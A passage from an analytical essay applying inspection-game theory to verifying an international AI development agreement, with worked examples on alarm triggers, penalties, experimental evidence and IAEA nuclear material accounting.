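q* = e / [e − (1 − a)β′(α*)],

where β′ is the slope of the curve, a negative number. Avenhaus and Zamir proved that no other equilibrium exists. The first equation contains only the inspected party's payoffs, yet it sets the inspector's error rates. The inspector's own costs appear only in the second, which sets the probability of a violation.

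Suppose there is a single chip report, with δ = 1, b = 2, h = 0.5, e = 0.3 and a = 0.6. Then α* ≈ 0.082, β* ≈ 0.65 and q* ≈ 0.23. The inspector raises an alarm at a gap of 5.6%, so the 6% gap would just trigger one. A violator escapes about 65% of the time and gains 1, and otherwise gets caught and loses 2. Its average loss is about 0.04, the same amount a compliant party expects to lose through false alarms. The 23% is the chance that the party cheats at all in this one-time decision, not a weekly rate.

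### Cheaper false alarms, fewer violations

Suppose the inspector finds a gentler response that halves e to 0.15. The middle column below shows what the inspector would do if the prior stayed at 23%, and the last column shows the new equilibrium.

| | e = 0.3 | e = 0.15, prior fixed | e = 0.15, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a violation | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Gap that triggers an alarm | 5.6% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
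| Likelihood ratio at the trigger | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| False alarm probability α | 0.082 | 0.24 | 0.082 |
| Miss probability β | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Posterior at the trigger | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With a trigger of 2.8%, a violator would expect to lose 0.85, so the inspected party would stop cheating. The inspector would then have no reason to keep the trigger that low. The two sides reach an equilibrium only when the trigger is back at 5.6% and the probability of a violation has fallen to 13%.

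The cost-ratio rule still holds. The slope of the curve, with its sign reversed, is the likelihood ratio at the trigger, so the equation for q* rearranges to

likelihood ratio = [e / (1 − a)] × (1 − q*) / q*.

This is the earlier rule with F = e, M = 1 − a and q* as the prior. The posterior at the trigger is F/(F + M), which is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 before the change and 0.15/0.55 = 0.27 after it. The prior shifts by just enough to offset the change in the inspector's losses, so the likelihood-ratio cutoff stays the same.

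An inspector with much to lose from an alarm invites cheating for the same reason. In Gan's illustrative payoffs for an AI pause, any response leads to a race. On the scale used here, those payoffs give e = 0.79 and 1 − a = 0.21. If the inspected party's payoffs stay the same, the trigger stays at 5.6%, but the probability of a violation rises to 61%. A response that does little damage when it is wrong would therefore deter violations even if the inspector raised no more alarms than before.

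The other parameters work differently. Each row below changes one of them from the starting case:

| | Gap that triggers an alarm | False alarm probability | Detection probability | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.6% | 0.082 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Penalty doubled (b = 4) | 7.3% | 0.034 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False alarms three times as harmful to the inspected party (h = 1.5) | 5.2% | 0.097 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
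| Noise halved (δ = 2) | 4.9% | 0.008 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Halving the meters' noise barely changes the detection probability. When b = 2, about a one-in-three chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating unattractive, so the inspector uses the better meters to raise fewer false alarms. An alarm is then such strong evidence that the inspector would act on it even with a low prior, and the party can cheat only 4% of the time before the inspector would lower its trigger. The better system has a tenth as many false alarms and about a sixth as many violations as the original, although its miss probability is slightly higher.

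Treating innocent parties more harshly has the opposite effect. It makes complying less attractive, so the inspector must detect more cheating to keep cheating from becoming the better choice, and both false alarms and violations become more common.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that decision theory suits games against nature but not games against a rational opponent. He called confusing the two the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy," as Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) recount in *Crime and Punishment*. Crusoe's preparations did not change the weather on his island, but a potential violator watches the inspector prepare and may change its plans.

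Tsebelis's best-known conclusion concerned crime. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give a simple version of the game. An offender gains g from a crime and pays a penalty p if an inspector looks. The inspector pays k to look and earns a reward r for finding a crime. Looking always reveals the truth. The equilibrium probabilities are

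crime = k / r and inspection = g / p.

The equilibrium crime rate does not depend on the penalty. If the penalty rises and inspections continue as before, crime is no longer worthwhile and offenders hold back. Inspectors then find little and inspect less, until crime is as worthwhile as it was before. With g = 5, k = 5 and r = 10, raising the penalty from 6 to 25 cuts inspections from 83% to 20% and leaves the crime rate at 50%. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behavior.

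In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, harsher penalties deter crime, but the model holds the chance of getting caught fixed. Kirstein points out that this assumes the enforcer has committed to an inspection rate in advance. Field studies have not settled whether harsher penalties deter crime. Rauhut and Junker cite a 2003 review that found no consistent effect of sentence severity on crime, and several studies that did find one.

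### When penalties do deter

In the game with noisy measurements, doubling the penalty b cut the probability of a violation from 23% to 17%, contrary to Tsebelis's conclusion. With the higher penalty, a lower probability of detection was enough to make cheating unattractive, so the inspector raised its trigger to 7.3%. A gap that large has a likelihood ratio of 3.8, compared with 2.4 at the old trigger, so it justifies an alarm at a lower prior probability of a violation.

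Without any measurement, Tsebelis's result again holds exactly. Avenhaus and Zamir consider an inspector that raises alarms at random. With the same payoffs, the inspector raises an alarm 40% of the time, and the party violates with probability 43%. Doubling the penalty reduces the alarm rate to 22% but leaves the probability of a violation at 43%.

*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) calls Tsebelis's claim the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and shows that it fails when the policymaker moves first, as an inspector does when it announces a binding rule. When both sides move at the same time, the claim holds only if the policy options are discrete and the change in payoffs is small. An inspector that can set its trigger at any gap has a continuous range of options, so the claim does not hold for it.

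In Kirstein's doping game, the test has only two results, clean or suspicious, and the penalty again has no effect on violations. The game has two equilibria besides the tyrannic one. In the "lenient" equilibrium, the official punishes only after a suspicious result, and not every time. In the "draconian" one, the official always punishes after a suspicious result and sometimes after a clean one. Suppose the test is right 80% of the time, and the official loses 0.3 from a wrongful punishment and gains 0.4 from a justified one. Athletes then dope 16% of the time in the lenient equilibrium and 75% in the draconian one, because punishing innocent athletes more often gives them less reason to stay clean. The threshold posterior is 0.43 in both cases, so the amount of doping depends on which equilibrium the two sides expect as well as on the official's payoffs.

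The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. *Inspection and crime prevention* describes a game in which the inspector collects the fine. The probability of a violation is c/[λ(l + f)], where c is the cost of an inspection, λ is the probability that it succeeds, l is the violator's gain and f is the fine. With λ = 0.8, c = 0.4 and l = 1, tripling the fine from 1 to 3 cuts violations from 25% to 12.5%, because the inspector has more reason to inspect. An AI agreement could do the same by having violators compensate the governments that caught them. But the game has no false alarms, and a government that profits from alarms would have a reason to raise more of them.

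William Bianco objected that police and offenders meet more than once. As Rauhut and Junker explain his argument, the two can strike a deal in which offenders commit no crimes as long as police do not inspect. The deal spares offenders the penalty and police the cost of inspection, and it can last if both expect to meet again often enough. Harsher penalties let the deal last with fewer expected meetings, and so reduce crime after all. Tsebelis answered that such deals are plausible only in small towns with few police officers.

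Two governments bound by an AI agreement resemble a small town more than a city, so the objection has more force here than it had against Tsebelis. But such a deal works only if each side would eventually find out if the other broke it. A secret training run may never be discovered, or it may succeed and leave the other side no later round in which to retaliate.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues tested a repeated game in which an employer could inspect an employee's work. The employer saw the payoffs from each round before deciding whether to punish or reward. When employers could punish or reward only after an inspection, punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally well. When they could act without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers who had both options mostly used rewards. An inspector watching for a secret run would rarely get such clear feedback after each round.

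Another objection is that a cautious government might just comply instead of playing the mixed strategy. In equilibrium, a party that violates expects no more than one that complies, and it risks losing 2 instead of 0.5. Kirstein cites Manfred Holler, who proposed in 1990 that players choose the strategy with the best worst case, and Donald Wittman, who replied that such choices are unstable. Wittman's reply seems right as long as the inspector can adjust, because an inspector that expects caution raises fewer alarms, which makes cheating profitable.

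### Where intelligence about the other side still counts

A government would normally estimate the prior from intelligence reports and the other side's past conduct, but acting on the estimate can make it wrong. Suppose the estimate is a 10% chance of cheating, and the inspector sets its trigger accordingly, with the costs above. It would raise an alarm only at a gap of 9.6% or more and would miss 92% of violations. A party with b = 2 would expect to gain 0.76 by cheating, so it would certainly cheat if it could work out the trigger. If the estimate were 40%, the trigger would fall to 2.5%, the party would certainly comply, and every alarm would be false.

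This criticism applies only to a party that reacts to the trigger. Some governments might keep an agreement even if cheating were perfectly safe, while others might cheat at almost any risk. An agency or company might also start a secret run without its government's approval. Past conduct and intelligence are evidence of which kind of party the inspector faces. Game theorists model this uncertainty by giving the inspected party a type, which it knows and the inspector does not.

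Suppose the inspector believes there is a 5% chance that the party will cheat regardless, a 40% chance that it is an opportunist with the payoffs above, and a 55% chance that it will comply regardless. The overall probability of a violation must then lie between 5% and 45%. The equilibrium value of 23% falls in that range, so the opportunist cheats just often enough, about 46% of the time, to bring the total to 23%. New intelligence changes the inspector's trigger only if it moves the range past the equilibrium value:

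| Will cheat regardless | Opportunist | Possible range | Prior in equilibrium | Gap that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5–45% | 23% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 70% | 5–75% | 23% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 5–15% | 15% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 40% | 30–70% | 30% | 4.2% |

In the second row, an intelligence report has made the party look much more opportunistic, but the right trigger is unchanged. In the third, opportunists are so unlikely that the inspector relaxes and any opportunist cheats. In the fourth, the party is so likely to cheat whatever the risk of detection that the inspector becomes strict enough to deter every opportunist. An intelligence service would therefore help more by judging whether a government would respond to the risk of detection than by giving a single probability of cheating.

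Using types also addresses the objection that governments do not toss coins. Suppose the gain from an undetected violation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, instead of being exactly 1, and only the inspected party knows its value. Parties with a gain above about 1.44 then cheat and the others comply, so no one decides at random. The inspector faces a 28% chance of a violation and sets its trigger at 4.6%.

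*Costly State Verification and Management Control Systems* (Banerjee, Sen and Srikant, 2018) analyzes a related case that combines known odds with a strategic choice. A project returns either nothing or a fixed sum, and only one player sees which. That player has agreed to share the return but can falsely report zero. The other player can pay to check. Some zero reports are honest, because projects fail with a known probability, and the rest are lies. If the sum is 100, checking costs 35 and a check that exposes a lie recovers everything, then 35% of zero reports are lies in equilibrium, which is the ratio of the cost of checking to the sum recovered. If half of all projects fail, partners with a successful project lie 54% of the time. If a quarter fail, they lie only 18% of the time, because with fewer honest zero reports it takes fewer lies to reach the same 35%. But if four projects in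 five fail, checking isn't worth its cost even when every successful partner lies. The known odds alone then determine the share of zero reports that are lies, which is 20%.

### What people do in inspection games

Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, and Rauhut and Junker report a direct test of the prediction about penalties with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. Each person kept one role for 30 rounds, with new partners every round. The penalty was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 for the other 15, and about half of the sessions began with the lower penalty.

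The table compares the equilibrium predictions with the observed rates. Each range covers the middle half of the 15 rounds.

| | Predicted | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, penalty of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

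Inspections fell when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis predicted, but theft also fell, which he did not predict. Rauhut estimated that the higher penalty lowered inspection by 15 percentage points, compared with a predicted 63, and theft by 21, compared with a predicted zero.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter because people are not fully rational. They simulated players who respond to the rates they have experienced so far. Without errors, the simulated players' average behavior came close to the equilibrium, even though they didn't know their opponents' payoffs. When chance made up about half of each decision, the simulation resembled the human results. Errors by the inspectors would explain part of the fall in theft, because people inspected about 40% of the time at the high penalty, and at that rate a theft loses 5 points on average. A fully rational thief would stop, but many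 people kept stealing, so they were making errors too.

*Encouraging compliance* (2012) compared fines for violators with bonuses for those who comply. The standard theory predicts that fines deter violations but bonuses encourage them, because an inspector who must pay a bonus each time an inspection finds compliance will inspect less often. In the experiment, fines did deter violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. Rewarding compliance may therefore do less harm than the theory suggests, and an agreement could avoid the problem by paying rewards from a separate fund.

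Banerjee and colleagues tested their own game on 58 management students in Calcutta over 25 rounds. Half of all projects failed. The penalty for a detected lie was either 80% or 100% of the return. Because the penalty went to the player who checked, the theory predicts that a higher penalty reduces lying as well as checking.

| Change | Lies, predicted | Lies, observed | Checks, predicted | Checks, observed |
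|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from 80% to 100%, return of 100 | 78% → 54% | 65% → 31% | 63% → 50% | 51% → 44% |
| Penalty from 80% to 100%, return of 150 | 41% → 30% | 53% → 41% | 63% → 50% | 58% → 55% |
| Cost of a check from 35 to 20, return of 100 | 54% → 25% | 31% → 29% | no change | 44% → 48% |
| Cost of a check from 35 to 20, return of 150 | 30% → 15% | 41% → 20% | no change | 55% → 59% |

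Only two of these changes, the falls in lying in the first and last rows, were too large to put down to chance. The study counts some of the others as confirming the theory, which overstates the evidence. The results support the claim that an inspector's own incentives affect how often others cheat, but they are too noisy to confirm the predicted sizes of the effects.

In a second study with 62 students, the player who checks reports could either play the inspection game, deciding each time whether to check, or buy a system that made successful lying impossible. At the lowest price, buying the system was worth 21 points on average, compared with 18.75 for playing the game, but about a third still chose to play. Those who played checked 86% of reports of zero, far above the predicted 50%, yet their partners lied more than 40% of the time instead of the predicted 25%. Governments that insist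 on judging each case for themselves might likewise pay for many inspections without deterring much cheating.

The first study also asked players who received a zero report how likely it was to be a lie. Their average answers stayed between 42% and 54% in all six settings. Given that half of the projects failed, the actual share of zero reports that were lies ranged from about 17% to 39%. The players' estimates hardly changed with the actual rate of lying, even though they had money at stake, had practiced for 25 rounds and could see their partner's incentives on the screen. An official estimating the chance that a foreign government is hiding a training run would have far less information.

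## Announcing the threshold in advance

An inspector that publishes its test before the inspected party acts can choose a test under which that party gains nothing by cheating, so it does not have to estimate the probability of cheating. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, brought this idea into inspection games. In that game, one player has promised to perform a duty, and the other, the inspector, may check from time to time. The inspector can announce the probabilities with which it will check, but the other player cannot announce its own probabilities because that would mean openly threatening to break its promise. Likewise, a government could publish its rule for judging gaps in chip reports, but a signatory to the agreement could not announce the probability that it would conduct a secret training run.

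*Inspection games*, a 2002 survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, calls this arrangement leadership and finds that it applies naturally to inspections. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) analyzed it for inspections over time in which false alarms are unavoidable. The inspector first announces which observations will lead to an alarm at every stage. The inspected party then decides whether to violate and, if so, how to spread the violation over the stages. Neither side can change its plan afterward. Avenhaus and Okada say that various international safeguards systems already work on this principle.

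### When cheating does not pay

As in the simultaneous game, the inspected party expects β − b(1 − β) from violating and −hα from complying, where b is its loss if caught and h its loss in a false alarm. The test deters it if

β − b(1 − β) ≤ −hα,

which rearranges to

detection probability ≥ (1 + hα) / (1 + b).

With b = 2 and h = 0.5, a detection probability slightly above one third is enough to deter a violation. If nothing followed an alarm, b and h would both be zero and detection would have to be certain. So detection rates alone can't show whether a verification system would deter anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response would deter violations, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts enforcement outside its scope.

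The next table shows what happens when the inspector announces different triggers for a single chip report, with e = 0.3 and a = 0.6 as before.

| Announced trigger | α | Party's payoff if it complies | Party's payoff if it violates | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.159 | −0.08 | −0.50 | −0.048 |
| 5.2% | 0.097 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.029 |
| 5.5% | 0.085 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.025 |
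| 6% | 0.067 | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.88 |
| 8% | 0.023 | −0.01 | +0.52 | −0.94 |

The party complies in the first three rows and violates in the last two. The inspector wants as few false alarms as possible, so its best choice is the highest trigger that still deters violation. That trigger is a gap of just under 5.6%, where violating and complying are equally good for the party and α is 0.082.

α is the same as in the simultaneous game because the same equation determines it. In that game, the equality keeps the party willing to cheat some of the time, whereas here it marks the weakest test that deters cheating. The inspector in the simultaneous game expects to lose about 0.02 through false alarms and 0.20 through violations. With an announced test, the party complies and the inspector loses only through false alarms, so its expected payoff rises from about −0.22 to −0.025. The inspected party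 expects to lose 0.04 in either game.

In the only equilibrium, the party complies even though it has nothing to lose by cheating. If it cheated at that exact trigger, the inspector could tighten the test very slightly and make compliance strictly better for the party, with almost no loss to itself. Avenhaus and Zamir recommend this slightly stricter test for inspectors that want real deterrence.

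Lowering the trigger to 5.2% as a safety margin adds only about 0.005 to the inspector's loss, through extra false alarms, and would still deter a party whose gain from cheating was 15% larger than the inspector thought. Raising the trigger to 6% adds about 0.85, because the party then cheats. An inspector that is unsure of the other side's payoffs should therefore err toward a lower trigger, as long as false alarms remain much less harmful than violations.

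Avenhaus and Okada show that the choice of α depends only on the party's gain from cheating and its penalty, each relative to the harm it suffers from a false alarm, and not on the inspector's own costs. They concede that in many practical cases nobody can estimate even a range for these figures. But finding the best test for a given α doesn't require them, so negotiators could settle the form of the test first and argue about α afterward.

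For monitoring with no fixed end, Avenhaus and Okada replace α and β with the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a violation, as in CUSUM. The inspector announces a test with a suitable pair of these averages. In this version the inspector eventually detects every violation, and the violator gains only by delaying the penalty. The version with α and β, both measured over the whole window, better fits a training run that can succeed before anyone detects it.

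### The false alarms that remain

Once the rule deters violations, the only remaining loss comes from responses to compliant parties, and even a mild response can be a burden. After some kinds of ambiguous findings, the IAEA commonly has the facility's nuclear material inventoried again, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes is slow and expensive. An inspector that applied the 5.6% trigger to every weekly report would impose something like this on a compliant government about four times a year.

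More evidence reduces this burden without weakening deterrence. With b = 2, the inspector still needs to catch only about a third of violations. It can do so with an α of 0.008 if it judges four reports together, or about 0.00003 if it judges 13. Avenhaus and Okada's model supports waiting for all the reports as long as an alarm at the end of the window works as well as an earlier one.

### Whether the inspector would really respond

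All of this assumes that the inspector will do what it announced. The main objection is that it would have no reason to:

1. The announced rule deters every party, so nobody cheats.
2. Every alarm must then be false.
3. Responding to a false alarm does harm and prevents nothing, so when the alarm comes, the inspector will prefer not to respond.
4. The inspected party can work this out in advance.
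5. A party that expects no response has nothing to fear from cheating, so the rule does not deter it.

The conclusion contradicts the first step. The same argument ruled out guaranteed compliance in the simultaneous game, so if nobody believes the announcement, both sides are back in that game, with its 23% chance of a violation.

The reasoning is valid, so any reply has to reject one of the steps. An automatic trigger challenges the third step by leaving the inspector no decision to make. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two kinds of agreement built on security features in AI chips. In the first, the chips only verify compliance. States understand that if they break the rules, others will retaliate, probably by no longer complying themselves, which would leave everyone in more danger. A government would be reluctant to carry out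 that threat over a 6% gap in one report. In the second, the parties write international rules that the technology helps to enforce.

Automatic enforcement works only on chips that carry the mechanism, and a secret run might use others. It would also respond to a broken meter as readily as to a violation. It therefore suits mild, reversible responses, such as holding back the next delivery of chips. But milder responses deter less, so the inspector has to catch more violations. If a violator loses 0.5 instead of 2, and an innocent party loses 0.1, the inspector has to catch two thirds of violations instead of one third. With four reports, this raises the false alarm probability α from 0.008 to 0.06.

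A separate body could make the decision instead, if false alarms harm it less than they harm the governments. Suppose its loss from a false alarm is 0.03 instead of 0.3, and it makes no binding promise. In the simultaneous game, the probability of a violation falls from 23% to 3%, and the governments' expected loss falls from 0.22 to 0.05. This provides most of the benefit of commitment without a binding promise. The body must still care somewhat about false alarms, because otherwise it has no reason to avoid accusing compliant parties. And if it can only declare a violation, while governments decide whether to impose sanctions, the objection applies to the governments.

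An inspector may also respond to protect its reputation. In the example, the inspector loses 0.3 once by responding to an alarm that is probably false. If ignoring the alarm meant that nobody believed the rule again, the inspector would lose about 0.20 in every later round. Responding is then worthwhile as long as the inspector values each round at least 60% as much as the one before. This reasoning can justify small sanctions in a long-lasting agreement. It doesn't justify a response that would destroy the agreement, because there would be no later rounds in which a reputation could help. It also doesn't apply to a private alarm, because nobody would know that the inspector had ignored it.

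The first step is also too strong, because no rule deters every government and company. An alarm is then real evidence, and responding may be worthwhile without any promise. By the cost-ratio rule, the chance of such a violation has to be at least as high as the violation rate in the simultaneous game:

| Reports judged together | Average gap that triggers an alarm | α | Chance of an undeterred violation that justifies responding |
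|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 0.082 | 23% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0.008 | 4% |
| 13 | 4.5% | 0.00003 | 0.02% |

With a single report and a 5% chance of an undeterred violation, an inspector acting in its own interest would not respond until the gap reached 12.6%. If it had announced a trigger of 5.6%, it would be bluffing about any gap between the two figures. With 13 reports, even a tiny chance of an undeterred violation makes the announced response worth carrying out.

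This is the most convincing of the replies because it does not require anyone to act against their interests, but it depends on the noise model. If a compliant party had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting meter fault that looked like a secret run, the test would raise an alarm for about a third of those faults, and false alarms would be more than ten times as common as in the last row. More reports would not remove these extra alarms, so the inspector would have to rule out such faults to make the rule more credible. When the evidence is weak, the inspector still needs a separate body, a reputation or an automatic response to make its announcement believable.

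### When the inspector is keener to convict

The inspected party can also influence the evidence. Liu (2018), in *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond*, models an inspector who neither commits to a threshold nor has to reveal one. The other player is either innocent or a criminal, and the threat of punishment doesn't change which. Both types try to look innocent, but this is easier for the innocent. The inspector sees noisy evidence and decides whether to convict. Liu proves that the inspector always uses a cutoff, convicting when the evidence is suspicious enough.

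Let w be the weight that the inspector gives to convicting a criminal relative to acquitting an innocent person, which Liu assumes is less than 1. As one would expect, a higher w makes the cutoff stricter in what Liu calls the "regular" equilibrium, where the criminal has a better than even chance of conviction and the innocent person does not. There can also be "benign" equilibria, in which both have less than an even chance of conviction. In the strictest and the most lenient of these, Liu finds that a higher w makes the cutoff more lenient.

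Suppose that avoiding conviction is worth 1, and that shifting the evidence by x standard deviations costs an innocent person 0.2x² and a criminal 0.5x². Liu's equations then give these conviction rates:

| | w = 0.90 | w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular equilibrium: criminals | 52% | 57% |
| Regular equilibrium: innocent people | 32% | 36% |
| Benign equilibrium: criminals | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Benign equilibrium: innocent people | 1.4% | 0.5% |

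At the inspector's best cutoff, the evidence is w times as probable from an innocent person as from a criminal. If w moves closer to 1, the evidence at the cutoff must distinguish the two less well. In the benign equilibrium, this happens when the cutoff becomes more lenient, because both then make less effort and the innocent lose most of their advantage. Even if everyone follows instructions, an inspectorate under pressure to catch more cheats could therefore catch fewer.

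The result depends on which equilibrium the two sides expect, which Liu's model does not determine. The model also leaves out deterrence, the main purpose of an announced rule, but it suggests another reason to announce one. In this example the inspector prefers the regular equilibrium and could bring it about by announcing the cutoff and keeping to it, since each type has a single best response. Liu thinks the benign equilibrium is most likely when evidence is scarce, as it would be in the first weeks after a secret run began.

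### Whether to publish the exact trigger

A violator that knows the exact trigger can stay just below it. Suppose a government can watch its own power meters during the week and knows that the alarm sounds at 5.6%. It can run the secret job until the gap reaches 5.5%, then stop. Its weekly chance of an alarm then falls from 35% to 8%, the same as an honest party's, while the amount it diverts rises from 4 points a week to about 5.5.

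Keeping the trigger secret would force this violator to leave a wider margin, but a test that also counts earlier reports is a better remedy. Even if the violator knew the CUSUM test's trigger of 4.4, a gap of 5.5% every week would set it off by the sixth week. To keep the running total from climbing, the violator would have to hold the average gap to about 2 points, which would stretch a 20-week run to more than 30 weeks. A published rule should therefore cover accumulated gaps as well as single ones.

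Secrecy also weakens deterrence, which depends on what the inspected party believes the trigger to be. If the real trigger is 5.6% but the party guesses 8%, it expects to gain 0.52 by cheating, so it will cheat. Other governments also could not check whether the inspector had ignored an alarm or used a stricter trigger against a rival than against an ally.

Against a violation of fixed size, choosing the trigger at random is no better than using a single trigger. If the inspector announces that it will use 4% or 8% with equal probability, the false-alarm rate α rises to 0.091, but the inspector misses 67% of violations and cheating is again worthwhile. A single trigger of 5.5% produces fewer false alarms and deters cheating.

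Randomness is more useful in deciding when to inspect. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector commits to the odds of an inspection in each period without revealing the dates, and the inspected party complies as long as inspections remain. An AI agreement could similarly publish the test for chip reports, its false alarm probability and its detection rate for a run of a given size, but keep the dates of extra meter readings secret. If negotiators insisted on a secret trigger, the inspector could deposit it with a neutral body before the reports arrived, so that the parties could later check that the inspector had followed it.

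## Fast and slow violations: the lesson of nuclear material accounting

A violator that knows the inspector's test must still choose how fast to cheat. It can take all the material at once and hope to finish before anyone reacts, or take a little at a time and hope that each theft is too small to distinguish from measurement error. IAEA inspectors have long had to guard nuclear plants against both strategies, and statisticians found that a test suited to one does badly against the other.

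### The IAEA's targets

The current IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the agency's targets. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The conversion time, as before, runs until the metal parts of a weapon are finished.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
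| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested its conversion plant and made every non-nuclear part of the bomb. They leave out transport and final assembly.

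The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on the conversion times. The traditional goals are to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside spent fuel, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The goal for plutonium metal is longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet it and still discover the diversion after a well-prepared state had finished the metal parts.

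At each plant, the inspection goal has a quantity component and a timeliness component. For the quantity component, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over a whole accounting period, usually about a year. For the timeliness component, they make extra checks during the year for the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability α very low, and its glossary gives 1% as an example, because inspectors have to investigate every false anomaly. Its targets for detection vary much more. When inspectors check a sample of items, they usually choose a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. The sample size is

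n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items in the store, β is the acceptable miss probability and D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty. If a store holds 250 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a thief must empty eight cans to get a significant quantity. Inspectors then need to check 7, 21 or 63 cans to reach the three levels. The formula assumes that they always recognize an empty can when they check one.

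### Material unaccounted for

Counting cans doesn't work in a plant that dissolves, mixes and pours its material. There, inspectors rely on the material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between what the books say the plant should contain and what the operator measures:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and measures 105 kg at the end. According to its records, 110 kg should be left, so the MUF is 5 kg.

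A plant that handles only countable items should have a MUF of zero. In other plants, measurement errors make some discrepancy normal. The IAEA expects this discrepancy to have a standard deviation of about 0.2% of the material for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. For waste stores, the figure is 25%.

A large plant handles so much plutonium that a measurement error of 1% can hide the loss of several bombs' worth. The table shows the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from one annual balance, with a false alarm probability of 1%.

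| Plutonium handled in a year | Standard deviation of MUF | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 0.8 kg | almost 100% |
| 220 kg | 2.2 kg | 90% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 9% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 1.3% |

At the largest plant, the annual balance is hardly more likely to raise an alarm after a theft than in a year without one. At a plant a hundredth of the size, measurements with the same relative accuracy would almost certainly detect the same theft. This is because the IAEA defines a significant quantity as a fixed number of kilograms, while measurement errors grow with the amount of material that passes through the plant.

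An operator that diverts material can hide the loss in the MUF or falsify the records. In "diversion into MUF," the operator removes material and adjusts the books to match, hoping that the resulting loss will look like measurement error. It can also shift the MUF toward zero by overstating quantities that inspectors rarely verify, such as discarded waste. In "diversion into D," named after the statistic that inspectors use to compare their measurements with the operator's, the operator leaves the books unchanged and so still declares the missing material. Inspectors can then discover the loss only by taking their own measurements of the containers. The tests below deal with diversion into MUF and assume that measurement error is the only error in the operator's figures.

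### Abrupt and protracted diversion

In an abrupt diversion, the operator removes a significant quantity in a single action. In a protracted diversion, the operator removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems* (Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues, 1982) gives typical durations of a week for abrupt diversion and a year for protracted diversion, and treats every other plan as falling between these two extremes.

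Near-real-time accounting was meant to help with both. The operator closes a balance every week or month instead of once a year, so less material passes through the plant between measurements. Suppose the plant that handles 8,000 kg a year closes a balance in each of 50 working weeks, and each weekly balance has a standard deviation of 1% of the week's 160 kg, or 1.6 kg. An abrupt loss of 8 kg is then five standard deviations. An inspector who judges each week separately and keeps the year's false alarm probability at 1% has about a 93% chance of detecting the loss in the week it happens, compared with 1.3% from the annual balance.

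A thief who takes 160 grams a week for 50 weeks gets the same 8 kg but shifts each balance by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If the weekly errors are independent, the weekly tests will detect the theft less than 2% of the time. In this example, weekly balances work well against abrupt diversion but are almost useless against protracted diversion.

The inspector could add several balances together and test the sum. In the next table, a plant closes 25 balances with independent errors, and a thief takes an amount equal to five standard deviations of one balance. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm over all 25 periods. The middle row divides the periods into five blocks of five, and the middle column assumes that the thief's five periods fall in one block.

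| Test | All taken in one period | Spread over five periods | Spread over all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each balance separately | 98% | 18% | 9% |
| Totals of five balances | 49% | 49% | 14% |
| Total of all 25 balances | 26% | 26% | 26% |

Each test does best against a different plan. Summing the balances adds up the small losses of a protracted diversion, but it also adds up the noise from periods in which nothing went missing. For an abrupt diversion, 24 of the 25 periods contribute only noise. No test can be best against both plans, because the best weights for the balances depend on when the thief takes the material.

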